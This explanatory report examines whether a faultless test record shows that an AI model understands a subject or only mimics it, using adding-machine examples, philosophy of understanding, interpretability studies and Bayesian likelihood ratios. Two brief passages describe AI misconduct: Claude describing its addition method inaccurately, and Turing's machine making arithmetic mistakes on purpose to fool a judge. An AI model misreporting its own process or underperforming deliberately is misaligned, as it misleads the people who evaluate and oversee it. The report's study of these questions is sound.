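# Errors and their absence as evidence of understanding in AI models

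## What it means to understand, to imitate and to make an error

AI systems such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in law, medicine and mathematics, often without a mistake that a reader can find. This may be because they understand the subject, or because training shaped them to produce answers that look competent. Philosophers have argued over that difference for decades, and researchers who test AI models need to define it in a way they can test. Errors are useful evidence because a mistake can reveal how a system works when a correct answer would not, as the simple case of addition shows.

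Three hypothetical adding machines work in different ways. The carrying machine uses the method children learn at school. It adds the units column, writes down the last digit, carries the rest into the next column and continues leftwards. The table machine stores the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looks up the answer instead of adding. The no-carry machine adds column by column, writes down the last digit of each total and discards the rest.

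| Sum | Carrying machine | Table machine | No-carry machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 + 46 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| 27 + 35 | 62 | 62 | 52 |
| 123 + 456 | 579 | no answer | 579 |
| 147 + 255 | 402 | no answer | 392 |

The table machine scores as well as the carrying machine on the 10,000 sums in the table. The no-carry machine gets only 3,025 of them right, those where neither column reaches ten. Its wrong answers are always too low by 10, 100 or 110, and anyone who has seen a handful of them can predict the rest. But the table has no entry for 123 + 456, which the no-carry machine answers correctly. The no-carry machine therefore implements more of arithmetic than the table machine does, even though it fails 70% of the test.

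### Understanding as a grasp of structure

In this report, a system understands a subject when it answers from an internal grasp of how the subject is structured, so that it also answers new and altered questions correctly. Mimicry means producing answers that look competent by a process that lacks that structure. The definition of understanding covers both what a system can do and how it does it, because otherwise a large enough lookup table would count as understanding. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind that passes for intelligent by storing a vast list of inputs and replies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this "Blockhead" as the extreme case of competence without understanding. For them, understanding a subject means grasping the connections that hold it together.

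The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. This student is the human version of the table machine. Several philosophers hold that such a student lacks the ability to say what would happen if things were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Elgin, de Regt and Wilkenfeld think that people who grasp how things connect can apply their understanding to new cases and draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of an unfamiliar one and foresee how changing one part will affect the others. Grimm similarly requires the ability to vary one element of a structure and anticipate the effect elsewhere, and Alison Hills speaks of "cognitive control" over the relation between a claim and its reasons.

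The phrase "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" comes from work on scientific explanation. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) hold that a generalisation explains an outcome only if it correctly predicts how the outcome would have changed under some intervention. A rough formula linking a plant's height to water and fertiliser qualifies if changing the water would change the height by about the amount the formula gives. They also give a counterexample that closely resembles the table machine. Galileo's law relates the height *h* of a fall to its duration *t* by h = at². One can add to the left-hand side the product (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ), which is zero only at the heights h₀ to hₙ. The altered law is correct only at those isolated points, so Hitchcock and Woodward do not count it as explanatory at all.

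Some philosophers deny that such abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires being able to get the colour right if it had been different, and Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". Morita (2024) replies that this argument conflates the abilities a person needs before they can know something with the abilities that make up understanding. The dispute is about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, and it doesn't change how well what-if questions test understanding.

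According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), a language model answering a what-if question must recognise that a premise has changed and then reason coherently under the new premise. A model that does both has internalised the structure "at least behaviorally". The qualification is sensible, because a lookup table could also hold answers to what-if questions that somebody had thought of in advance.

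What-if questions also show that the carrying machine is no great mathematician. Ask what 27 + 35 would be if people carried at eight instead of ten, and someone who understands place value will work out 64. The carrying machine, with ten built in, still returns 62. Understanding comes in degrees, and Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose a scale of them for algorithms, that is, step-by-step procedures. Their example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

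- Level 1 asks for a result in a simple case, such as 24 and 15.
- Level 2 asks for each step of a calculation.
- Level 3 asks for general instructions, for instance as computer code.
- Level 4 asks for an explanation suited to a given audience, or for an example with a stated property, such as the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55.
- Level 5 asks what happens when someone alters the inputs or the procedure itself.

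Reid and Vempala note that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels, and the carrying machine is such a script. Hitchcock and Woodward similarly grade explanations by the range of changes under which they continue to hold. By this measure, Newton's account of falling bodies is deeper than Galileo's because it also covers a fall on Mars. So the claim "this model understands addition" is incomplete unless it specifies how much the questions can vary.

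Consciousness is a separate matter from understanding. De Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from actual understanding and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Many people feel sure that they know how a helicopter gets its lift but explain it wrongly when asked. If the feeling is such a poor guide in people, its presence or absence in a machine doesn't show whether the machine can handle altered questions.

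### Shortcuts, and the mixture inside real models

Storing answers is one way to be right without grasping the structure of the subject. Another is to use a shortcut, which relies on a surface cue that accompanies the right answer in familiar data but does not make it right. For example, a pupil whose exercise book prints all the carrying sums on right-hand pages can learn to carry the ten whenever a sum is on a right-hand page, and will do well until the layout changes.

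Real language models do not fit neatly into these types. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. The model used neither a memorised table nor the school method. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, which matches how people write about addition but not what the model had done. The parallel paths are a strange way to add, but unlike a table, they reflect the structure of addition.

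The same research separated recall from reasoning. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could have memorised the answer, "Austin". Anthropic found an intermediate representation of Texas in the model and replaced it with one of California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so these findings show that the model used a structured process but do not rule out others. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models normally combine memorised fragments and shallow correlations with compact general mechanisms. On that view, one should ask which mechanism handles a particular task, because a verdict on the whole model would average over very different mechanisms.

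### Kinds of error

A visible error is a mistake that the tests and judges being used can detect. The no-carry machine makes no visible errors if it is tested only on sums in which no column reaches ten. It also makes none, on any sums, if the judge forgets to carry too. A finding of no errors therefore depends on the test and the judge as well as the machine.

Errors also differ in their causes, the simplest of which is a missing fact. Deleting the table machine's entry for 27 + 35 makes it fail on that sum only, and restoring the entry fixes the error. A language model that lacks a fact can invent one. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, and that a signal for familiar names turns this refusal off. When a name is familiar but the model has stored nothing else about the person, the signal may still fire, and the model makes something up.

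A slip is a failure to correctly carry out, on one occasion, a procedure that the system has. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied slips in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model's wrong digits were typically off by one. The paper proposes that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ, and then rounds it down to a whole carry. Φ is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits total 14 and the units digits 11, so for the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. A small random error in the estimate would not change the carry when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 0.98 it could push the estimate past 1 and produce a carry that should not exist. The model's errors did cluster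 near such thresholds. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal state, could often recover the correct digit when the model had written a wrong one, and a check based on such readings corrected many answers.

A systematic error recurs predictably because a wrong rule or a shortcut produces it, like the no-carry machine's 52. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports a subtler case in small models from 2023 and 2024. A language model writes a sum from left to right, so it must choose the first digit before it has worked out the carries from the right. The paper proposes that the models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if the units column supplies one. A model following this rule doesn't check the units column, so it has to guess, and half the time it begins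 the answer with 3 instead of 4.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the models Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. The match is less close than it appears, because the calculation treats all nineteen possible column totals as equally common. With random digits, a total of nine turns up one time in ten, which would lower the prediction to 95%. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because both models did well on sums where looking ahead one column is enough and struggled on sums whose middle digits total nine.

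A single wrong answer may not show whether a modelslipped or followed a wrong rule. For 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, just above a threshold, so the noisy estimate described by Wen and colleagues is likely to give a first digit of 3, which would be a slip. The look-ahead rule can lead to the same mistake, but then the rule itself is at fault. The two explanations predict different results for 250 + 140, where Φ is 0.90. The look-ahead rule still leaves the model guessing, while a slightly noisy estimate should usually be right. The two groups studied different models, and they may both be correct about their own. Telling slips from wrong rules takes many sums, chosen so that the explanations predict different failures.

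The idea of a slip rests on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is what a system does on one occasion under particular limits. A child may fail a test because the wording confused her. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists the format of the question and restrictions on the output among the things that can hide a model's ability in the same way. A system can also perform well without competence, as the table machine does when it gets all of its 10,000 sums right with no competence in addition. People who judge machines by human habits can therefore mistake a failure for a lack of competence, or a success for evidence of it.

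### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program with millions to over a trillion adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets their values. The first stage is text prediction. The model receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it maximises

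Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where uᵢ is the token to predict, the *k* tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. The result can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and good replies.

Next, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training moves the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and programming, developers also use automatic rewards, where a program checks the answer and returns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In a common version of this method, the model produces several answers to one problem, and training favours those that scored higher than the others.

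Every stage in this outline scores what the model produces, not the process that produced it. A process that works like a table and one that works like carrying therefore earn the same reward wherever their answers agree. The argument from imitation starts from this point, but training may still produce something other than tables. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a model seems merely to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as a compact general procedure replaces many stored cases.

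How much such a change matters depends on the questions that come later. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases a model learned from. For the table machine, it would be the pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and nobody could tell it from the carrying machine by its answers inside that range. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested models on addition inside and outside their training range. The rule for addition is the same for longer numbers, so a model that had the rule should get gradually worse at most, as limits of memory or precision begin to matter. Their models were almost perfect up to the number lengths they had trained on, and collapsed beyond them. They then tried six remedies from earlier research. Many moved the point of collapse to longer numbers, some by a good distance, but none removed it.

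## Why a faultless performance might not show understanding

The models in Barman and colleagues' experiment added almost perfectly as long as the numbers had a familiar length. A tester who never tried longer numbers would have found no mistakes and had no reason to doubt that the models had the rule for addition. The argument from imitation extends this worry to AI models in general. It has three premises:

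1. Training rewards output that looks competent, whatever process produces it.
2. More than one process can produce that output, including some that lack the structure of the subject.
3. The usual tests resemble what the model trained on.

If all three are true, a mimic would pass the usual tests about as often as a model that understands, so passing them does not favour understanding over mimicry. This does not show that the model is a mimic, and settling the question requires other evidence.

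### Where the argument comes from

The worry is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a person. He thought a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but could not arrange words to suit whatever people said to it. It might also do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that such machines "did not act from knowledge, but solely from the disposition of their organs".

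Descartes thought that reason can be used in any situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and no machine could hold enough arrangements to handle everything in life. A clock, for example, keeps better time than any person but has no reason. On this view, excellence at one task is not evidence of a mind, and failure at other tasks shows that the excellence came from a special arrangement of parts. Descartes was confident that every machine would fail at some tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that he would therefore have accepted conversation as a good test of his belief that machines cannot think.

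Turing (1950) proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He noted that oral examinations already use a version with a single respondent to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical one. A candidate who had only memorised the sonnet and a commentary would soon run out of answers to what-if questions like these.

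Turing pointed out that a machine built to play the imitation game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because a judge might otherwise recognise it by its accuracy. Mistakes that look human therefore don't guarantee a human-like process any more than correct answers do.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything a judge types during an hour-long conversation. Its programmers have listed every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. Block credits the machine with "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought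 of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Brilliant games played this way are not evidence of the man's own chess ability.

Daniel Dennett was more favourable to the Turing test. In his chapter *Can Machines Think?* (1985), he treated it as a "quick probe", a short test that stands in for a much larger range of abilities. He compared it to judging whether a city is great by checking whether a visitor, on a randomly chosen day, can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish. These things do not make a city great, but they seldom occur together in a place that lacks the rest. A small town could pass by hiring musicians, players and a cook and renting a Rembrandt, so the probe works only if nobody prepares for it. Firschein (1986), in *Turing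 Tests*, a note to an AI mailing list, reported Dennett's complaint that people had misunderstood and misused the test. In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett later defended its basic idea as ordinary science, since thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects.

Shlomi Sher's essay *On Artifice and Intelligence* (April 2023) applied the question to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Such a model is trained to imitate intelligence by any means available. Sher asked whether GPT-4 did this by becoming intelligent or in some other way. Celebrity impersonators illustrate the second possibility, since they can reproduce a singer's voice and gestures without having lived the singer's life.

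### Looking competent and being correct

The premise about training applies to some kinds of training more than others. Blackwell puts it strongly in *Fluency as Validity*, arguing that next-token prediction selects for text that looks like competent reasoning and that validity is "orthogonal" to that objective. But much of the text that models learn from is correct, so a model predicting the next digit in a worked sum will usually do best by predicting the right one.

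Later training can be stricter. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, only correct answers are rewarded, however fluent the wrong ones are. But the program checks only the answer, so it is safer to say that training rewards answers, whatever process produces them, than to say that it rewards answers that look right.

Becoming competent is sometimes the easiest way to look competent, so mimicry is not necessarily the likely outcome. Sher gives the example of someone pretending to be a taxi driver. An impostor who has to take real passengers to real addresses every day will have to learn to drive and find the streets, and will then differ from a real taxi driver only in lacking a licence.

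An adding machine that looks up every answer in a table would need 10²⁰ entries to handle numbers with up to ten digits. A machine that carries needs only the hundred single-digit sums and one rule for the carry, however long the numbers are. A system with limited storage that has to get long sums right is therefore under pressure to find some rule.

Trained networks sometimes learn the structure behind their data. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) collects several cases. Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that they could accurately read the board position from its internal state. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It computed its answers with trigonometric identities, which nobody had taught it. It learned this method through grokking,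 in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples.

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, accepts that networks may develop such representations simply because they help with prediction, and that this usefulness does not yet amount to grasping meaning. But a model can grasp structure even if it learned that structure only because it helped with prediction. If the model's representation of the board also guides its moves in positions unlike those in training, it has grasped some of the structure of Othello.

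Training can also favour a shortcut. A pupil whose book prints all the carrying sums on right-hand pages can tell when to carry by looking at the page, which is less work than adding the column. What a model learns depends on whether its training includes cases where the shortcut fails.

### How many processes could really do it

Block's machine shows that sensible conversation is possible without intelligence, but only in principle. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. But someone who suspects that a real AI model is a mimic needs to describe a way of mimicking understanding that could exist in practice.

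No one could build a table that stores a reply to every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ inputs would remain. Gilestro concludes that any machine people could build that passes a demanding conversation test must be doing something more interesting than looking up replies.

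Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses limits of this kind to defend the test. He wants to reconcile the common view among philosophers that passing is not sufficient for intelligence with the feeling that only "orneriness" would make anyone deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a questioner asks unpredictable questions until the chance of being fooled is as small as the questioner likes, though never zero. Shieber argues that a conversation can show in this way that a machine produces sensible replies without an impossibly large store of them. Block's machine would need such a store, so no judge will ever encounter one, although it remains logically possible.

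The defence depends on the questions being hard to predict. People ask the same things again and again, so a modest store of replies can cover a large share of their questions. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, makes a different objection, that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a sufficiently good examiner could tell that even this machine lacks intelligence. Block had considered one such test, asking about events since the programmers finished their list, and answered that an intelligent castaway would not know about them either.

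Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Gilestro conservatively estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, some 30 to 100 times as much. The model cannot have stored all that text, so it must have compressed it. But he notes that models do memorise particular passages, rare facts and test questions, and that the file-compression program gzip also exploits regularities in text without understanding any of it.

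Size also doesn't rule out shortcuts and wrong rules, which can be very small. The no-carry machine is simpler than the one that carries. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that played a psychiatrist by looking for ranked keywords. If a patient wrote that her father was afraid of everybody, "father" outranked "everybody", and the program asked what else came to mind about her father. If it found no keyword, it returned to an earlier remark containing "my" or used a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

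More than one process can produce competent-looking output, but fewer can do so as the range of questions widens. A keyword program can handle a short chat about someone's family. If an informed and suspicious person can ask anything for an hour, a keyword program will fail within minutes, and a lookup table with answers to everything they might ask will not fit in the universe.

The fact that a model learned from human text doesn't settle whether its answers are echoes. Block accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it. He objected to the conversation machine because somebody had already thought of each of its replies. A language model may repeat a stored proof in one answer and work out a new sum in the next, and only the proof is an echo in his sense.

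### Tests that resemble the training

*The flawed Turing test* uses an analogy to show how preparation can make a test less informative. A school inspector is impressed by pupils' answers, then learns that the principal knew roughly what the questions would be and that the whole school had spent three years on eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. The pupils do know something, but the inspector can no longer judge their general education. By contrast, a machine built to track rats that unexpectedly passed a Turing test would be far more impressive, because nobody had prepared it for conversation.

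Language models fall between the school and the rat-tracker. They train on vast amounts of conversation and exam material, sometimes including the test questions, but nobody can drill them on everything a judge might ask.

Even a new question can resemble the training data in a way that makes a shortcut work. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott describes a test of language inference on which BERT, an early language model, did well. Certain words in the questions gave away the answers, and BERT's high score measured its ability to pick up those cues. Once researchers removed them, BERT scored no better than chance.

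*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) discusses Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person talks to the system for a while and notices nothing wrong. An aggressive prober knows how such systems work and looks for where they break. Rapaport points out that people who accept an AI-written summary at the top of their search results have in effect judged a friendly test, usually without realising it. The two methods gave very different results for programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simple lines of questioning exposed all of them as programs in the 1990s.

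The premise therefore describes a habit that testers can change. Of the sums set for the adding machines, 147 + 255 is the most useful, because it exposes both the table machine and the no-carry machine. A tester who has some idea of how a mimic might work can choose questions that it would get wrong. If a model answers those questions correctly, its answers are evidence against that kind of mimicry.

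### When doubt cannot lose

A determined doubter can reply that if the model passed, the test must have resembled its training. Trott calls the general position "axiomatic rejection", the view that language models cannot understand by definition, so any test they pass must be a bad test, even one that people accept as a measure of human understanding. The opposite position is the "duck test", which judges understanding by behaviour alone. Trott leans towards the duck test, but wants both sides to commit to what would count as evidence.

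Gilestro extends this complaint by describing what he calls the mimicry trap. People start out committed to the view that some entity cannot have an ability. When the entity behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they redescribe the behaviour as imitation so that they can keep their view.

Gilestro's historical case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems printers refused to publish in 1772 because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her orally and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He named no fault that a better poem could have corrected, so no poem of hers could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the reasoning, not the moral situation.

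He finds the same pattern in animal research. In an experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a sugar reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball instead, which simple copying does not explain. Sceptics still described insects as driven by reflex.

Gilestro offers seven tests for recognising the trap. Failing any of the first three is enough to diagnose it. The other four describe objections that can be reasonable in a particular case but become suspect when someone uses them against every result.

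| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | No result would change the doubter's mind |
| Invisible absence | The doubter says that something unobservable is missing |
| Ontological precedence | The conclusion follows from what the entity is, whatever it does |
| Consistency | The doubter would not apply the same standard to people |
| Goal-post | The criteria change after a system meets them |
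| Mechanism | The doubter dismisses a performance because of the process underneath |
| Contamination | Learning from data counts against a machine, but education does not count against a person |

He also challenges doubters to say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry, if models keep improving as they have for five years until they match or exceed human experts even on unfamiliar problems. An acceptable answer must describe a test that someone could run, that would count equally in favour of a human or an animal that passed it, and that is fixed before the results arrive.

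Luciano Floridi's account of AI as "agency without intelligence" is Gilestro's main example of a position that fails. Floridi holds that intelligence requires engaging with meanings and that language models work only on the form of texts, so they lack intelligence however well they perform. The logic is sound, but according to Gilestro, Floridi never says what observation would show that a model was engaging with meanings, so nothing a model does can count as evidence for or against his conclusion.

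The underlying point can be put in terms of probability. Let E be the hidden quality that "real" intelligence supposedly requires, B the evidence from behaviour and M the evidence about the system's internal mechanism. If E makes no difference to anything observable, then

P(B, M | E) = P(B, M | not E),

and no amount of evidence can raise or lower the probability of E. Science accepts plenty of unobservable things, such as electrons, but electrons make a difference to what instruments record.

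Mimicry in the sense of missing structure can be detected, unlike a hidden quality of this kind. The no-carry machine lacks a rule for the carry, and this shows in its workings and in its answers to some sums. So a person can doubt that a model understands without falling into the trap. Gilestro accepts several such doubts and regards three as relevant and unsettled: whether a model's words connect to the world through perception and action, whether a model can recognise norms of correct usage as norms, and whether training on the next token yields only a simulator of discourse. He also accepts as legitimate the claims that meaning requires a body or a part in social life, but he thinks they concern something other than the ability to solve varied problems.

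The remaining two objections are that models have no goals of their own and that benchmarks reward fluency and skill at taking tests. Gilestro accepts both as criticisms of particular systems and measurements, but not as grounds for dismissing all of them in advance. The objection about benchmarks comes closest to the argument from imitation. On contamination, he likewise accepts checking whether test questions were in the training data as routine good practice, but not assuming that they must have been. Such checks also meet his demand for consistency, because examiners discount the marks of a student who saw the exam beforehand.

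Gilestro goes further and argues that the burden of proof has shifted to those who flatly deny that the models are intelligent, because researchers have looked inside the models and have not found the lookup tables that sceptics expected. This is a fair argument against lookup tables but a weaker one against shortcuts, which take up little room. Finding a representation of the board in an Othello model also doesn't show how a chatbot answers legal questions.

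The argument from imitation still holds in a narrower form, applied to one test at a time. Training rewards answers regardless of how the model produces them, so a model could feasibly have learned a process that lacks the structure of the subject but still answers every question in some sets correctly. If a test contains only such questions, passing it gives no reason to think the model understands the subject rather than using that process. Anyone who argues this way has to describe the suspected process well enough to say where it would fail. For instance, a doubter who suspects that a model adds without carrying should predict 392 for 147 + 255, and drop the suspicion if the model reliably gets such sums right. The doubter may then suspect a different rule, but has to say beforehand which sums it would get wrong.

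## How much evidence a record without errors provides

A doubter who can name the sums that a suspected process would get wrong can also estimate how often that process would pass a test. With that estimate, anyone can calculate how far a good result should change their mind. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. Let U be the hypothesis that a model understands a subject, M the hypothesis that it is a mimic of some specified kind, and D the test result. Then

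P(U | D) / P(M | D) = [P(U) / P(M)] × [P(D | U) / P(D | M)].

The left-hand side is the odds of U against M after the test, and P(U) / P(M) is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model understands, divided by its probability if the model mimics. A ratio above 1 favours understanding, a ratio below 1 favours mimicry, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

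An error-free record therefore provides no evidence of understanding only when the mimic is as likely to produce it as the system that understands. For example, the table-lookup adder and the carrying machine are both certain to get two-digit sums right, so the ratio is 1 after one sum and still 1 after all 10,000. For Gilestro's unobservable quality, the ratio is 1 on every possible test.

A record without errors can even be evidence against understanding. A person who understands addition but gets 2% of sums wrong has a 45% chance of answering 40 two-digit sums in a row correctly, while a lookup table of the answers is certain to get them all right. Forty correct answers therefore favour the table by a little over two to one.

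### A worked example

Most of the mimics that people suspect in practice make some errors. Suppose that a system that understands gets 98% of both familiar and unfamiliar items right, and that a mimic gets 95% of familiar items and 60% of unfamiliar ones right. A correct answer to a familiar item then multiplies the odds that the system understands by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and a correct answer to an unfamiliar item multiplies them by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.63. Correct answers to 40 familiar items multiply the odds by (0.98/0.95)⁴⁰ ≈ 3.5, and correct answers to 10 unfamiliar items multiply them by (0.98/0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 135. One error multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 on a familiar item and by 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 on an unfamiliar one.

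| Record | Probability if the system understands | Probability if it is the mimic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 familiar items | 45% | 13% | 3.5 |
| 39 of 40 familiar items | 36% | 27% | 1.3 |
| 10 of 10 unfamiliar items | 82% | 0.6% | 135 |
| 9 of 10 unfamiliar items | 17% | 4% | 4.1 |

Someone who initially thinks mimicry is ten times as likely as understanding should raise the probability of understanding to 26% after correct answers to the 40 familiar items, or to 93% after correct answers to the ten unfamiliar items alone. About 158 correct answers to familiar items would provide as much evidence as those ten.

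Nine out of ten on unfamiliar items is slightly better evidence of understanding than a perfect score on 40 familiar ones, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many errors a model that only mimics understanding would have made on the same questions. An error on an unfamiliar item still counts heavily against understanding, and offsetting it takes about six more correct answers to unfamiliar items, or 96 to familiar ones.

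### Related items and unknown mimics

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are independent, so that a mimic that got the first nine right is no more likely to get the tenth. But test writers often make many items from one template by changing the names and numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the mimic has learned a trick that solves all ten unfamiliar items, and that it otherwise solves none. Ten correct answers then give a ratio of 0.82/0.60, or about 1.4, instead of 135.

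*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns tests that try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, covers cases where results within a family of items are partly correlated. The standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 100 items provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. This correction is only a rough guide for records with no failures, and the paper recommends a statistical model in which the failure rate varies from family to family. If the ten unfamiliar items form one family with a ρ of 0.1, the mimic's chance of a perfect score under that model rises from 0.6% to 3.6%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 135 to about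 24.

Tests of AI models often contain related questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) sorted the questions in widely used tests into clusters and found fewer independent samples than questions.

Testers also seldom know the mimic's pass rate, so they have to average the probability of the result over the rates they think possible. If the mimic's rate on unfamiliar items is equally likely to be 60% or 95%, it has a 30% chance of giving ten correct answers, and the ratio is only 2.7. Nearly all of that 30% comes from the stronger mimic, since the weaker one would hardly ever get ten right. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the ratio is 9. The ratio of 135 applies only to the mimic in the example.

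### Sober, Mayo and Dijkstra on finding nothing

The philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihood ratios to examine the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Suppose people are more likely to find a fossil intermediate between two species if the species share an ancestor than if they do not. Then failing to find one is less likely if they share an ancestor, so the failure is some evidence against a shared ancestor. But if people have hardly dug, they would probably have found nothing either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the failure is only weak evidence.

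If a mimic would make an error on a short test 10% of the time and a system that understands would make one 2% of the time, an error favours mimicry by five to one. A clean result favours understanding by only 1.09 to one.

Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. A net that lets every fish shorter than ten inches escape catches only longer ones, so the catch cannot show whether the lake has small fish. Similarly, a judge who forgets to carry misses arithmetic errors, so a record without errors from that judge cannot show whether the model made any.

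Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges evidence for a claim by what the test could have detected. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (Cella and Martin, 2023) describes the weak and strong forms of her idea of severe testing. In the weak form, results that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method would probably have missed any flaws in the claim. In the strong form, a claim is supported if a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in it found few or none. Mayo measures severity by the probability that the results would have fitted the claim worse if the claim were false.

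The mimic in the worked example would have made at least one error on the 40 familiar items with a probability of 87%, and on the ten unfamiliar items with a probability of 99.4%. These probabilities are the severity with which a record without errors tests the claim that a model is not the mimic. Even a score of nine out of ten on the unfamiliar items has a severity of 95%, because the mimic would score lower that often. The 87% looks more impressive than the likelihood ratio of 3.5 for the same record because it leaves out that a system that understands would also make an error more than half the time. For the table machine on two-digit sums, the severity is zero, because the table machine would make no errors.

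*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a severe test for algorithms that predict, for example, which applicants will do well in a degree programme. Such an algorithm may have learned to predict race or gender instead. The test compares how well the algorithm predicts an acceptable outcome with how well it predicts the forbidden one, and an algorithm that predicts the forbidden one at least as well will very probably fail. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race. Coston treats such a failure as inconclusive, because a sound algorithm can also fail the test.

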